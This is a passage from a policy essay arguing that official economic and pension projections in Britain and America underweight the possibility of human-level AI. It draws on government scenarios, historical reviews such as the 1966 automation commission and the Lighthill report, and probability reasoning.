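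AI then changed so much that officials rewrote all the scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites measurements by METR, a group that tests AI models. In March 2024 the best models could complete software tasks of about 4 minutes roughly half the time, and by February 2026 they could do so for tasks of 12 hours. The table summarises the new scenarios, and its last column gives the OBR projection closest to each.

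| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Growth | Jobs | Closest OBR projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Minimal boost | Losses mostly in junior roles | Baseline |
| Open Frontier | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Modest boost | Many layoffs in exposed sectors | Higher productivity |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Back to early-2000s rates | Unemployment stable | Higher productivity, but much sooner |
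| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Weak demand cancels most of the gain | Unemployment at recession levels | Halved wage share |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Post-war boom rates | Unemployment above recession levels | None |

The OBR's baseline resembles the least eventful of the five scenarios. In the Augmented Growth scenario, the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, compared with about 16 per cent at the OBR's baseline rate. Growth of a third would put GDP about 15 per cent above the baseline by 2040. In the OBR's higher-productivity scenario, GDP rises slightly further above the baseline, but only by 2075-76.

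The Government Office for Science did not estimate how likely each scenario is, but it expects AI to become the main source of Britain's continued productivity growth. In the OBR's forecast, AI provides about a fifth of productivity growth in 2030-31 (0.2 points out of 1.0), and the long-run baseline allows for little more than a quarter in the 2040s. The two bodies therefore disagree about the normal course of AI as well as the extremes.

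The Department of Health and Social Care tested its strategies against the three scenarios with the most capable AI. It treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption because it thought the main question was how well the health system would use the technology. The OBR's projection of health spending, by contrast, is part of a baseline in which AI adds only a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth.

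### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

American intelligence analysts took up the subject earlier but had less to say about it. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) describes AGI as a system that may one day match a person's capacity to understand and learn. Its chart of AI's development runs to 2060, with the note that AGI's "emergence and capability are unclear". According to the council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040*, the series looks two decades ahead to help each new administration write its national security strategy, and does not offer a specific prediction.

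That caution was reasonable before ChatGPT, but it was of little use to planners because the same note would apply whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2060.

Congress has since gone further, using the defence act for the 2026 budget year to order the Secretary of Defense to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, count this provision among the most notable of the act's nearly two dozen on AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), from AGORA's online archive of AI laws, requires the committee to write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must also study how the technology could develop over several time horizons, what adversaries might do with it, and how commanders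 could override it. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part will be public.

The law links AGI planning to budgeting within the Pentagon. The department's chief financial officer sits on the committee, which must set out broad needs for funding, staff and infrastructure, along with measurable goals to support budget decisions.

Congress did not ask for the probability of AGI, and defence planners may not need to know it. They routinely prepare for wars they consider unlikely, because being unprepared could be far worse than preparing for a war that never happens. CBO's baseline, by contrast, is a middle estimate, so an unlikely outcome barely affects it, however serious the consequences would be.

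### Economists who mention AGI and set it aside

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, considers what human-level AI might do to growth. It collects estimates of AI's effect on GDP, which for the United States range from about 1 to 45 per cent over ten years. These estimates all assume that AI replaces only some human labour. If AI could do every human task, the Council writes, growth would rise to 45 per cent a year, a figure it takes from a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson.

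The two 45 per cent figures are easy to confuse. An economy that grows by 45 per cent over ten years ends up 1.45 times as large, but one that grows by 45 per cent a year for ten years ends up 41 times as large.

The Council of Economic Advisers puts AGI "generally outside the scope" of its analysis. It says it concentrates on data that people can see and measure today because AI's future is uncertain. This is a sensible rule for a survey of current trends but a poor one for a long-term outlook, because the Council itself expects future AI to be very different from today's and names five large companies that are trying to build AGI or superintelligence. The Council also helps prepare the economic forecast for the president's budget, which puts growth at 3.0 per cent a year.

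The Council's use of current data is also sometimes unconvincing. AI investment added to GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, and the Council thinks this seems to rule out the lowest estimates, including Acemoglu's. But spending on data centres counts towards GDP while they are being built, whether or not AI later raises productivity.

Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a note for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas from June 2025, drew the extreme cases on a chart. It shows American GDP per person since 1870 and four possible paths to 2050:

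- growth continues at its historical rate of about 1.9 per cent a year
- AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade
- machines surpass people and learn to produce everything, and output shoots upwards (a "benign" singularity)
- machines surpass people and turn against them, humanity dies out, and output falls to zero

Wynne and Derr see little evidence for putting much weight on either of the last two. They prefer the 0.3-point boost, which would leave GDP per person in 2050 about 3 per cent higher, or "not earth shattering". That is the lowest figure in a Goldman Sachs range. The median, 1.5 points, would raise GDP per person by about 16 per cent, and the highest, 3 points, by about a third. So even without a singularity, their calm conclusion depends largely on choosing the lowest figure.

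The chart attracted more attention than the conclusion. The columnist Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, remarked that central banks rarely model the economic effects of human extinction. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objected that the two extreme lines are not based on any model, regression or spreadsheet. That is true, although Wynne and Derr call the lines hypothetical and present the note as their own view, not the Fed's. A hand-drawn line can remind readers that an outcome is possible, but an actuary could not use it to set a contribution rate. Of the two extreme lines, only the steep upward one matters for pensions, because no contribution rate would help if humanity went extinct.

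### The Prime Minister's warning of November 2026

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November 2026 that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls this a tipping point, because people might not fully understand the resulting systems or be able to control them. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree international rules that keep humans in control. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) had announced an AI taskforce in July.

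Burnham was drawing on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript by one of the MPs who questioned him, includes the letter's main passages. The institute reports that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. It is "highly uncertain" but believes that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems.

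The October Budget included another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. In its forecast for the same Budget, the OBR kept AI's contribution to productivity growth at 0.2 percentage points a year.

These two decisions can be consistent. A government can prepare for a danger it thinks unlikely, and AI could become dangerous without making the economy much more productive. But Burnham also told the MPs that AI would bring "huge societal gains" in the next decade, including in productivity. If he meant gains that would show up in GDP, he expects much larger ones than the forecast behind his own Budget assumes.

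Hackers had recently attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested they had used AI. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. The new Cabinet committee is meant to promote AI's benefits as well as manage its dangers, so it could also examine how AI would affect the pensions the department pays.

### Why the scenarios do not reach the budget

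The Government Office for Science hopes the whole government will use its scenarios as a "shared baseline". It encourages departments to do so and offers to help, but does not require them to. Thirteen departments and agencies, including the Treasury, took part in its workshops, but the OBR and the Department for Work and Pensions are not listed among them. The outside advisers included Anton Korinek and a member of the Windfall Trust. The OBR cites both Korinek and the Trust on how AI could affect taxes, so it and the Government Office for Science already draw on some of the same expertise.

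The budgeting instruction in the American defence act covers only the Pentagon's own decisions. In Britain, the OBR could adopt the AI scenarios at its own discretion, but ministers would probably need a new law to force it to do so.

An order alone would not solve the problem, because the five scenarios have no probabilities and so cannot provide a single central forecast. A finance minister has to set tax rates and spending in pounds, and a central forecast determines whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal targets.

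A minister would learn more from seeing possible futures separately than from a forecast that averages them by probability. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, an AI boom lifts tax revenue 20 per cent above the baseline, and in the other, mass unemployment pushes it 20 per cent below. Their average is the baseline, so including them would not change the forecast, although revenue would be 20 per cent away from it in either case.

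Forecasters would also have to convert "recession-era" unemployment, or a score of four out of five for labour displacement, into the numbers a budget model needs: productivity growth, employment, the wage share and interest rates for every year until 2075-76. The Government Office for Science describes 2030 in detail and the years to 2040 in a few paragraphs, so a forecaster would have to make up the remaining 35 years. Some of the missing numbers may come from the government's Future of Work Unit and a planned AI Economics Institute, which are to study automation's effects in more detail.

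The scenarios already suit a fiscal projection in one respect. They leave out any new action by the British government so that departments can use them to test policies. The OBR's baseline likewise keeps policy broadly unchanged.

### Stress tests for the public finances

Parliament or Congress could connect the two kinds of work by requiring fiscal forecasters to run a few AI scenarios through their models and publish the results beside the baseline. Since the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators have similarly made large banks show they could survive a severe recession, without claiming that one is likely. In 2017 the OBR tested the public finances in this way, using a scenario the Bank of England had designed for banks.

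The Transformation Economy shows what an AI version might involve. In that scenario, the Government Office for Science assumes that only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs. The OBR considers a tenth of the labour force exposed to substitution. If AI replaced all of these workers and half stayed unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by 5 percentage points to about 10 per cent, well above the peak of around 7 per cent in the downturn that the OBR uses as a guide.

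Much of the profit in this scenario goes overseas, which would considerably increase the revenue loss in the OBR's labour-share illustration. The OBR assumes there that the profits that replace wages are still taxed. If the government could tax none of them, the loss would rise from 3.8 to 9.2 per cent of GDP (the 46 per cent tax rate on wages, applied to 20 per cent of GDP).

That is an upper limit. The scenario's weak growth is also more plausible for a few years than for several decades. The Government Office for Science attributes it partly to unemployed and badly paid people spending less, and governments and central banks can usually counter weak spending with lower taxes or interest rates. Still, a stress test should identify rules that fail badly in some futures, even if those futures aren't the most likely, and then look for cheap precautions. Paying for pensions only from a tax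 on wages is one such rule. Congress could, for example, pass a law now that starts taxing other income for Social Security if the labour share falls below a set level. The law would cost almost nothing if wages held up.

Scenarios that the economist Arnold Kling wrote around 2005 show how such work could go wrong. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* returns to these scenarios, which considered both whether AGI succeeds and whether the government cuts pensions and health benefits. If output per person grew more than fivefold by 2025, Kling wrote, America would pay off its debts "the way someone who wins a million-dollar lottery pays off a car loan". Output per person grew far less than that. Kling's logic was sound, but a government that had borrowed in expectation of that growth would now be in serious trouble.

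If an official forecaster published a scenario with an AI boom, ministers might be tempted to commit the extra revenue before it arrived, as Congress was with the surpluses projected in 2001. Forecasters could reduce this risk by keeping AI scenarios out of the tests for fiscal targets and by always including at least one in which AI reduces tax revenue.

The Government Office for Science added the Augmented Growth scenario in 2026 partly to balance risks with opportunities. That was reasonable, but a minister could use the same argument to tilt the whole set, so it would be safer for an independent forecaster to choose the scenarios. Richey's complaint about lines without a model would also apply to a careless stress test. Economists now have several models of automation to work from, but these produce enormously different results, so a forecaster would need to publish the assumptions as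 prominently as the results.

Even a good stress test would leave ministers with some hard decisions, because the scenarios can call for opposite policies. If AI made the country much richer, raising the pension age in the 2030s might cause needless hardship. If AI progress stalled, putting off the increase would add to the debt. The test would show how much harm each mistake would do, but ministers would still have to judge how likely advanced AI is before choosing a policy.

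## Doubts about AI progress as a reason for leaving it out

Stress tests could show ministers how advanced AI would affect the public finances, but not how likely it is to arrive. Many people think it is too unlikely or too distant to belong in an official projection, and history gives this view some support. Automation alarmed Americans in the early 1960s, and in 1972 some scientists expected machines to surpass human intelligence by 2000. In both periods a government body asked for an independent opinion. The sceptics were mostly right both times, and ignoring AI would have made forecasts only slightly less accurate throughout the twentieth century.

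Other arguments for leaving AI out are that it has had little visible effect on productivity so far, that nobody can give a date for human-level AI, and that a central projection is supposed to show a middle outcome rather than an exceptional one.

### The 1966 commission on automation

American unemployment stayed high for a decade after the Korean War, and many people blamed machines. Some feared that automation would eventually leave few jobs for people. In August 1964 Congress created a commission to study the problem. The New York Review of Books wrote that its purpose was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Its 14 members included union leaders, the head of IBM, and the economist Robert Solow, whose theory of growth underlies the models that CBO and the OBR use today.

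The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected the view that a "glut of productivity" was about to make paid work obsolete. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 3.2 per cent a year since 1947, up from 2 per cent a year over the previous 35 years. The commission accepted that the increase was substantial, but found no sharp break in technical progress and expected none in the next ten years.

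The commission attributed unemployment mainly to weak demand, which the government knew how to raise. It reasoned that unemployment stays level only if output grows as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, minus any fall in working hours. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by 2.4 per cent a year, about 0.4 percentage points too slowly, and unemployment rose. After 1960 tax cuts helped raise growth to about 4.5 per cent a year. Unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965, even though machines kept improving. It was 3.8 per cent when the commission reported in February 1966, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014).

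Events over the next decade supported the commission's view of technology. It expected productivity in the whole economy to keep growing at about 2.8 per cent a year, and growth slowed sharply after 1973. The commission was too hopeful about jobs, projecting 18 million more by 1975 on the assumption of 3 per cent unemployment. The economy added only about 15 million, and unemployment averaged 8.5 per cent that year. A deep recession after the 1973 oil shock, rather than automation, caused the difference.

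But the commission looked only ten years ahead, as Congress had asked. It also admitted that nobody could know whether the computer was more revolutionary than the telephone or electric power. Its principle that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" holds only while people are needed for the work that remains. Higher demand reduced unemployment in 1965 because firms had to hire people to produce more. If machines could do most jobs, firms could meet the extra demand by buying machines instead.

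Despite its doubts, the commission recommended a minimum income for families and public jobs for people no other employer would hire. It also saw value in a permanent body of private citizens to forecast social change, because a government with a monopoly on forecasting might suppress some forecasts for political reasons.

### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications to fund AI research. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, for an outsider's opinion, and he spent two months reading and consulting researchers. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy describes him as a famous hydrodynamicist who listed many authors but cited no specific papers.

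The Council published his survey alongside replies from four other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill wrote that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". Machine translation had cost enormous sums and produced very little of use. Computers could recognise spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary. After 25 years of work, chess programs played like experienced club amateurs.

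Lighthill attributed much of this to the "combinatorial explosion". When a program solves problems by trying out possibilities, the number it has to check multiplies with every step it looks ahead. If a game offers 30 moves at each turn, there are 810,000 possible sequences of four moves and 656 billion of eight, so faster computers make little difference. Programs did well only if people had supplied detailed knowledge of the problem, such as a formula for judging chess positions, so Lighthill considered the intelligence in them to be human. He expected AI to split over the next 25 years into specialised tools for particular industries and sciences.

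Lighthill concluded that a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge was unrealistic in the twentieth century. Respected scientists had written to him predicting an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by 2000. Lighthill was right, but he was too pessimistic about some applications. He called reading handwriting "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks had machines that could read handwritten cheques. A computer also beat the world chess champion in 1997, though largely through fast search guided by human knowledge, as Lighthill had described.

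His diagnosis no longer applies because researchers changed their methods. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text rather than working through possibilities with hand-written rules, so they closely resemble the general learning systems that he thought so remote. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist who replied to the survey, had objected that nobody could yet know "how far (or how soon)" researchers might overcome the combinatorial explosion.

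In his 1973 survey of AI, Lighthill thought that speculation about anything after 2000 was too uncertain to mention, let alone to influence research funding. This was sensible advice for a council awarding grants for a few years. But a 75-year pension projection made that year would have run to 2048, and he declined to offer any opinion on the last 48 years. His survey still led much of the British academic establishment to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

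### Bostrom and his critics in 2003

Thirty years later, the journal *Futures* published an exchange about a longer period. Bostrom argued that machines had a substantial chance of outsmarting people within fifty years, and that the possibility deserved serious attention. He thought human-level AI needed a way to take in information and act on it, fast enough hardware, and the right software. In his view, video cameras, loudspeakers and robotic arms already met the first need.

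For hardware, Bostrom used estimates of the human brain's processing power ranging from 100 million to 100 billion MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The best supercomputer when he wrote ran at about 10 million. IBM planned to finish one called Blue Gene, with more than 1 billion MIPS, around 2005. Reaching the highest brain estimate would take another hundredfold increase, or between six and seven doublings. At two years per doubling, which he considered conservative, supercomputers would reach that estimate before 2019.

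The hardware forecasts have held up well. If each floating-point calculation counts as one instruction, IBM's Blue Gene/L reached only about 0.28 billion MIPS in 2005, and IBM's Roadrunner passed 1 billion in 2008. But the American supercomputer Summit passed 100 billion in 2018, as Bostrom had predicted.

Bostrom was less accurate about where the software would come from. He suggested copying the brain, either by working out its principles or by using future nanotechnology to scan one in complete detail. Today's neural networks are only loosely based on the brain, and nobody built them by scanning one. But Bostrom had also allowed for methods nobody had yet thought of, so his conclusion did not depend on either of these. It needed only two premises: the human brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, and nobody had a good reason to rule out building it within fifty years.

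Bostrom answered five commentators in a follow-up article, *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*. One broadly agreed with him, another thought human-level AI undesirable, and the other three challenged his argument.

Ellen Jenkins agreed that the subject deserved attention but doubted that human-level AI was likely. She thought Bostrom had confused progress towards AI's "immediate and plausible goals" with progress towards autonomous, hyper-intelligent beings. Bostrom replied that he knew most researchers were working on smaller problems and that his argument did not assume otherwise. Jenkins described the field of 2003 accurately, but ordinary research has led further than she expected. The neural network design behind today's language models came from work on machine translation, which Lighthill had described as AI's most notorious disappointment. Several of the world's largest companies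 also now openly aim to build AGI.

Jenkins was also astonished that Bostrom called input and output a trivial problem, since culture and emotion shape how people perceive the world. Bostrom replied that people with severe sensory or motor disabilities can develop normal intellects with far less input than computers already receive. His reply is convincing for intellectual work, much of which people can give to a machine as text, but less so for physical work, because attaching an arm to a computer is much easier than getting the arm to nurse a patient.

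Jerry Ravetz thought that anyone who knew how often IT systems malfunction would give up "fantasies" about machines getting ever smarter. On this view, as software grows it becomes so bulky and full of errors that faster computers bring no benefit. Bostrom answered that the problem mainly affects traditional AI, which tends to fail completely when something is slightly wrong. Brains work reliably despite unreliable parts, and machines modelled on them might do the same. Bostrom has been right about capability, since larger neural networks have generally performed better than smaller ones. But Ravetz had a point about reliability. Language models still make strange mistakes, so firms have good reason to be slow to trust them.

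Steve Fuller accepted that superhuman computers might be built but doubted their importance. He argued that history depends on knowledge available to "a critical mass of reasonably well-resourced people", and that Bostrom had given no reason to think ordinary middle-class people would have such computers. Bostrom replied that AI programs would be very cheap to copy, and that even a few of them could affect everyone through their inventions.

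Access has not been the main obstacle. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16 per cent used it daily. Still, Fuller raised the most important objection for economic projections, which is that a technology changes the economy when people use it widely, and that can be long after its invention.

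### What AI could do by December 2026

Fuller also expected computers to solve familiar problems faster but probably fail at new ones. Mathematics now provides the clearest evidence against him. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, May 2026). In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Lighthill had named theorem-proving as an area where the combinatorial explosion cancelled out any gain from faster computers.

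However, mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof line by line, so a model can make many attempts and discard the failures. Computers cannot check most office work this way.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports how well OpenAI's AI agents perform on the company's own research. In October 2026 the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. That is very fast progress, but people still had to step in on more than half of these tasks. Success also varied widely between kinds of work. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

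For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. It found that none of the models met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

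AI can solve problems that the best mathematicians failed to solve for decades, yet still do an ordinary week's work less well than a competent researcher. It does not yet do most of the intellectual work people do. Sceptics also have good reason to distrust benchmark scores, because Epoch found that two models with nearly the same score performed very differently on real tasks. But a model's getting four-fifths of the way to a professional standard is poor evidence that the remaining fifth will take fifty years.

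Businesses are further behind. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of American firms use AI, and more than 60 per cent of those in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported some effect on operating profit, no more than before.

### Whether, when and how fast

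People who doubt AI progress may mean that human-level AI will never exist, that it is a long way off, or that it will change the economy slowly once it exists. These doubts are easy to confuse because a disappointing AI product can seem to support all three.

The evidence has weakened doubts about whether human-level AI is possible more than it has weakened the other doubts. Lighthill thought general systems could not cope with large bodies of knowledge, Ravetz thought complexity would defeat them, and Fuller thought they would fail at new problems. Progress since then has undermined all three arguments. Nobody has shown that AI will learn to do everything a skilled worker does, but sceptics now have to explain why progress would stop short of that.

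Even well-informed critics were usually doubting something else. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed Bostrom's 2014 book on machines far more intelligent than people. He thought the book demolished the "null hypothesis" that people could keep ignoring the subject, but he also reported the doubts of three researchers:

- Robin Hanson argued that innovation is spread across so many people and places that no single project could race ahead of the rest of the world
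- Katja Grace found little evidence that technologies improve faster when they receive more funding
- Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might stop machines from becoming much more intelligent than people

These are objections to a sudden leap far beyond human ability, and none of them implies that machines will fail to match people. In Bengio's scenario, computers might be as smart as humans and have quick access to much more knowledge. Such computers could do most intellectual work, so pension and tax projections would need to allow for them even if he was right about the limit.

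Timing remains much more uncertain. Enthusiasts' predictions have often been decades too early, and the weaknesses that Epoch found might take years to fix. In the 2014 book, Bostrom wrote that experts gave human-level AI "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed in 2025 and 2026 saw a 14 per cent chance that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030.

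An error of several decades may not matter in a long projection. If someone expects human-level AI in 2030 and it arrives forty years later, in 2070, that is still before either the British or the American projection ends. Brundage noticed a similar confusion in newspaper articles that used the limits of existing AI to dismiss warnings about superintelligence, even though the people giving those warnings often agreed that it might be decades away.

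Of the doubts about AI progress, the one about how quickly AI will change the economy has been weakened least by the evidence. Three-quarters of American firms do not use AI, and many of those that do see no effect on their profits. Older technologies also spread slowly, as two studies for the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress show. Frank Lynn found that, for 20 major innovations, the average time from basic discovery to commercial product fell from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after the Second World War. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries and found that firms first used an invention about 14 years after its discovery, on average, and that it took another 1 to 15 years for half the firms in the industry to adopt it.

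If researchers build human-level AI in 2040 and it spreads at the slow end of Mansfield's range, it will reach half of all firms 29 years later, in 2069, which both projections still cover. The first 14 of those years also seem much too long for AI, because developers already sell new models soon after training them.

The commission concluded from these studies that most discoveries that would have a significant economic effect within ten years were already in "a readily identifiable stage of commercial development", so forecasters could look for them among existing products. AI has reached that stage today, and official forecasters include a small allowance for it. Slow adoption is a good reason to keep the allowance small for the 2020s and early 2030s, but a much weaker reason to keep it small until 2100.

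### An unknown date is not a zero probability

The American pension actuaries say that future innovations are extremely difficult to foresee, and this is certainly true of human-level AI. But a projection that leaves it out because its arrival date is unknown has the same numbers as one made by someone certain it will never arrive. Bostrom cautioned against certainty in either direction, writing that "in the absence of evidence, we should not rule out either alternative".

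A small chance each year adds up over a long period. If the yearly chance is p, the chance that human-level AI arrives within n years is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance in any one year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 31% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 53% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 78% |

The real yearly chance would rise as researchers solved the remaining problems, or fall if progress stalled. Still, the table shows that even a small yearly chance adds up to a large one over several decades. To keep the chance over fifty years below 5 per cent, a forecaster has to put the yearly chance at no more than about one in a thousand. That estimate may have been reasonable in 1966, but it is very hard to defend now that AI agents complete nearly half of OpenAI's shorter research tasks on their own.

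Actuaries cannot tell in which year a particular 40-year-old will die, so they give each year a probability. They can base those probabilities on records of millions of deaths, whereas human-level AI has never arrived before, so any probability for it will be a rough judgement. But leaving it out of a projection in effect gives it a probability of zero, which is also a judgement, and the evidence for zero is worse than for most of the alternatives.

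### Does a low probability belong in a central projection?

A forecaster could accept all of this and still leave the baseline unchanged. A central projection shows a middle outcome, so something with a 20 or 30 per cent chance does not belong in it. AI researchers have sometimes considered the most dramatic outcomes unlikely. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wanted to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", according to *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*.

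The argument works well for a ten-year budget but less well for a projection to 2090, because the chance that human-level AI has arrived keeps growing. If the chance of arrival is 2 per cent each year, the cumulative chance passes one half after about 34 years, or around 2060. After that, a forecast that leaves out human-level AI no longer describes the middle outcome, unless AI has almost no effect on the economy even decades after it arrives.

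The middle outcome can also move while the chance is still below one half. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI makes growth faster than it would be in any future without AI. The half of all futures below the middle outcome then all come from the 70 per cent without AI. This moves the middle outcome from the 50th percentile of the futures without AI to about the 71st (0.5 divided by 0.7). If growth without AI follows a bell curve centred on 1.6 per cent, with about two-thirds of outcomes between 1.2 and 2.0 per cent, the middle outcome rises to about 1.8 per cent. That increase of 0.2 percentage points is as large as the OBR's whole central estimate of AI's effect. For wages or tax revenue, the middle outcome could move in either direction, because AI might raise or lower them.

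Leaving out advanced AI is a bigger problem for ranges than for baselines. A range meant to cover 95 per cent of outcomes leaves out only 2.5 per cent at each end. If advanced AI has even a 10 per cent chance of pushing growth or life expectancy above the range, the range is too narrow, even if its central projection is sensible. This applies to ranges based on past variation, such as the United Nations' ranges for life expectancy and the American actuaries' simulations of the pension deficit.

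Forecasters who do not want to put a probability on advanced AI could instead state that their ranges apply only if it does not arrive. The Social Security Administration gives a similar warning about its simulations, but does not mention AI as a reason the future might be different.

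## Fear of ridicule, professional caution and short political horizons

A forecaster could warn readers about advanced AI in one sentence, without estimating anything. Hardly any do, perhaps because they doubt AI progress, though some may also be afraid of looking foolish. That fear probably helps explain why official projections ignored AI for so long, but it doesn't explain well why the projected numbers have barely changed since agencies began to discuss AI openly.

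Other possible reasons are the rules forecasters must follow, the credibility they gain by agreeing with one another, elections, the lack of an obvious response to AI, and a prudent reluctance to count on growth that may not come.

### What an official risks by raising the subject

An official who proposes a scenario with human-level AI loses standing if colleagues laugh at it, while leaving it out is safe as long as everyone else does the same. If AI then transforms the economy, nobody can blame one forecaster for an omission they all made. John Maynard Keynes described a similar incentive among investors in 1936, writing that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

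Let q be the chance that colleagues laugh, c the damage to the official's career if they do, v the chance of being proved right before retirement, and b the reward for having been right. Speaking up pays only if:

v × b > q × c

Suppose an actuary ten years from retirement thinks human-level AI has a 1 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. That makes the chance 53 per cent over a 75-year projection, but only 10 per cent before she retires. If the reward for being proved right is as large as the damage from ridicule, she will keep quiet when she thinks the risk of ridicule is above 10 per cent, even though she thinks human-level AI will probably arrive within the projection period.

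The formula leaves out the benefit to the country. It also shows why this problem is worst for long projections. A 45-year-old who works on a projection to 2100 would be 119 when it ends, so she can't expect praise or blame for its later decades.

If this explanation is right, officials' private views should be bolder than their reports, and retired officials should speak more freely than serving ones. The silence should also end fairly suddenly once respected people raise the subject, because each person who speaks makes it safer for others to do so.

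### From embarrassed academics to embarrassed officials

Bostrom has given several explanations for why people neglect the long-term future. In an early explanation, from a 2006 talk published as *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he blamed mental biases, especially "scope neglect", rather than ridicule. Researchers had asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. Their average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Bostrom thought people might similarly fail to care more about a risk when it threatens everyone.

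Scope neglect might explain why ministers pay no more attention to a huge possible change than to a small one. It explains forecasters' behaviour less well, since their models calculate the size of the effects for them. Forecasters would have to neglect scope earlier, when they choose which scenarios to run.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, came closer to discussing official projections. He listed population policy, though not pensions, among the areas in which people argue from "implicit assumptions about the future of humanity". He thought people usually treat the distant future as entertainment or project their hopes and fears onto it, and seldom see it as a subject they should try to be right about.

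By 2015 Nick Bostrom was naming embarrassment as a cause of the neglect, though he was speaking of academics. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile, quotes him as saying that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject, and that "academics don't want to be conflated with flaky, crackpot type of things".

In the profile, Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, called it "ridiculous" to discuss such things so early. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that "nobody responsible" would predict anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. His wording suggests that a researcher who made such a prediction risked looking irresponsible as well as mistaken.

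But these scientists also believed what they were saying. AI researchers met in 2009 to discuss long-term dangers, and Bart Selman, one of the organisers, said the general view was that the subject was interesting but "it's not going to happen". David McAllester, who led the panel on long-term outcomes, disagreed and was uncomfortable telling people that they were 99 per cent certain to be safe for fifty years. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether scientists dismiss such dangers because they fear being mocked or because they find the idea absurd.

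Attitudes changed quickly once the subject had money and well-known supporters. In 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on AI safety, and Khatchadourian writes that researchers applied for the money "rather than mock him". This fits the view that fear of ridicule had discouraged interest in the subject, although rapid advances in neural networks had also given researchers a better reason to take it seriously.

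Even people who took the subject seriously introduced it cautiously. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) call machines far more intelligent than people a "speculative prospect" in the first sentence of *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*.

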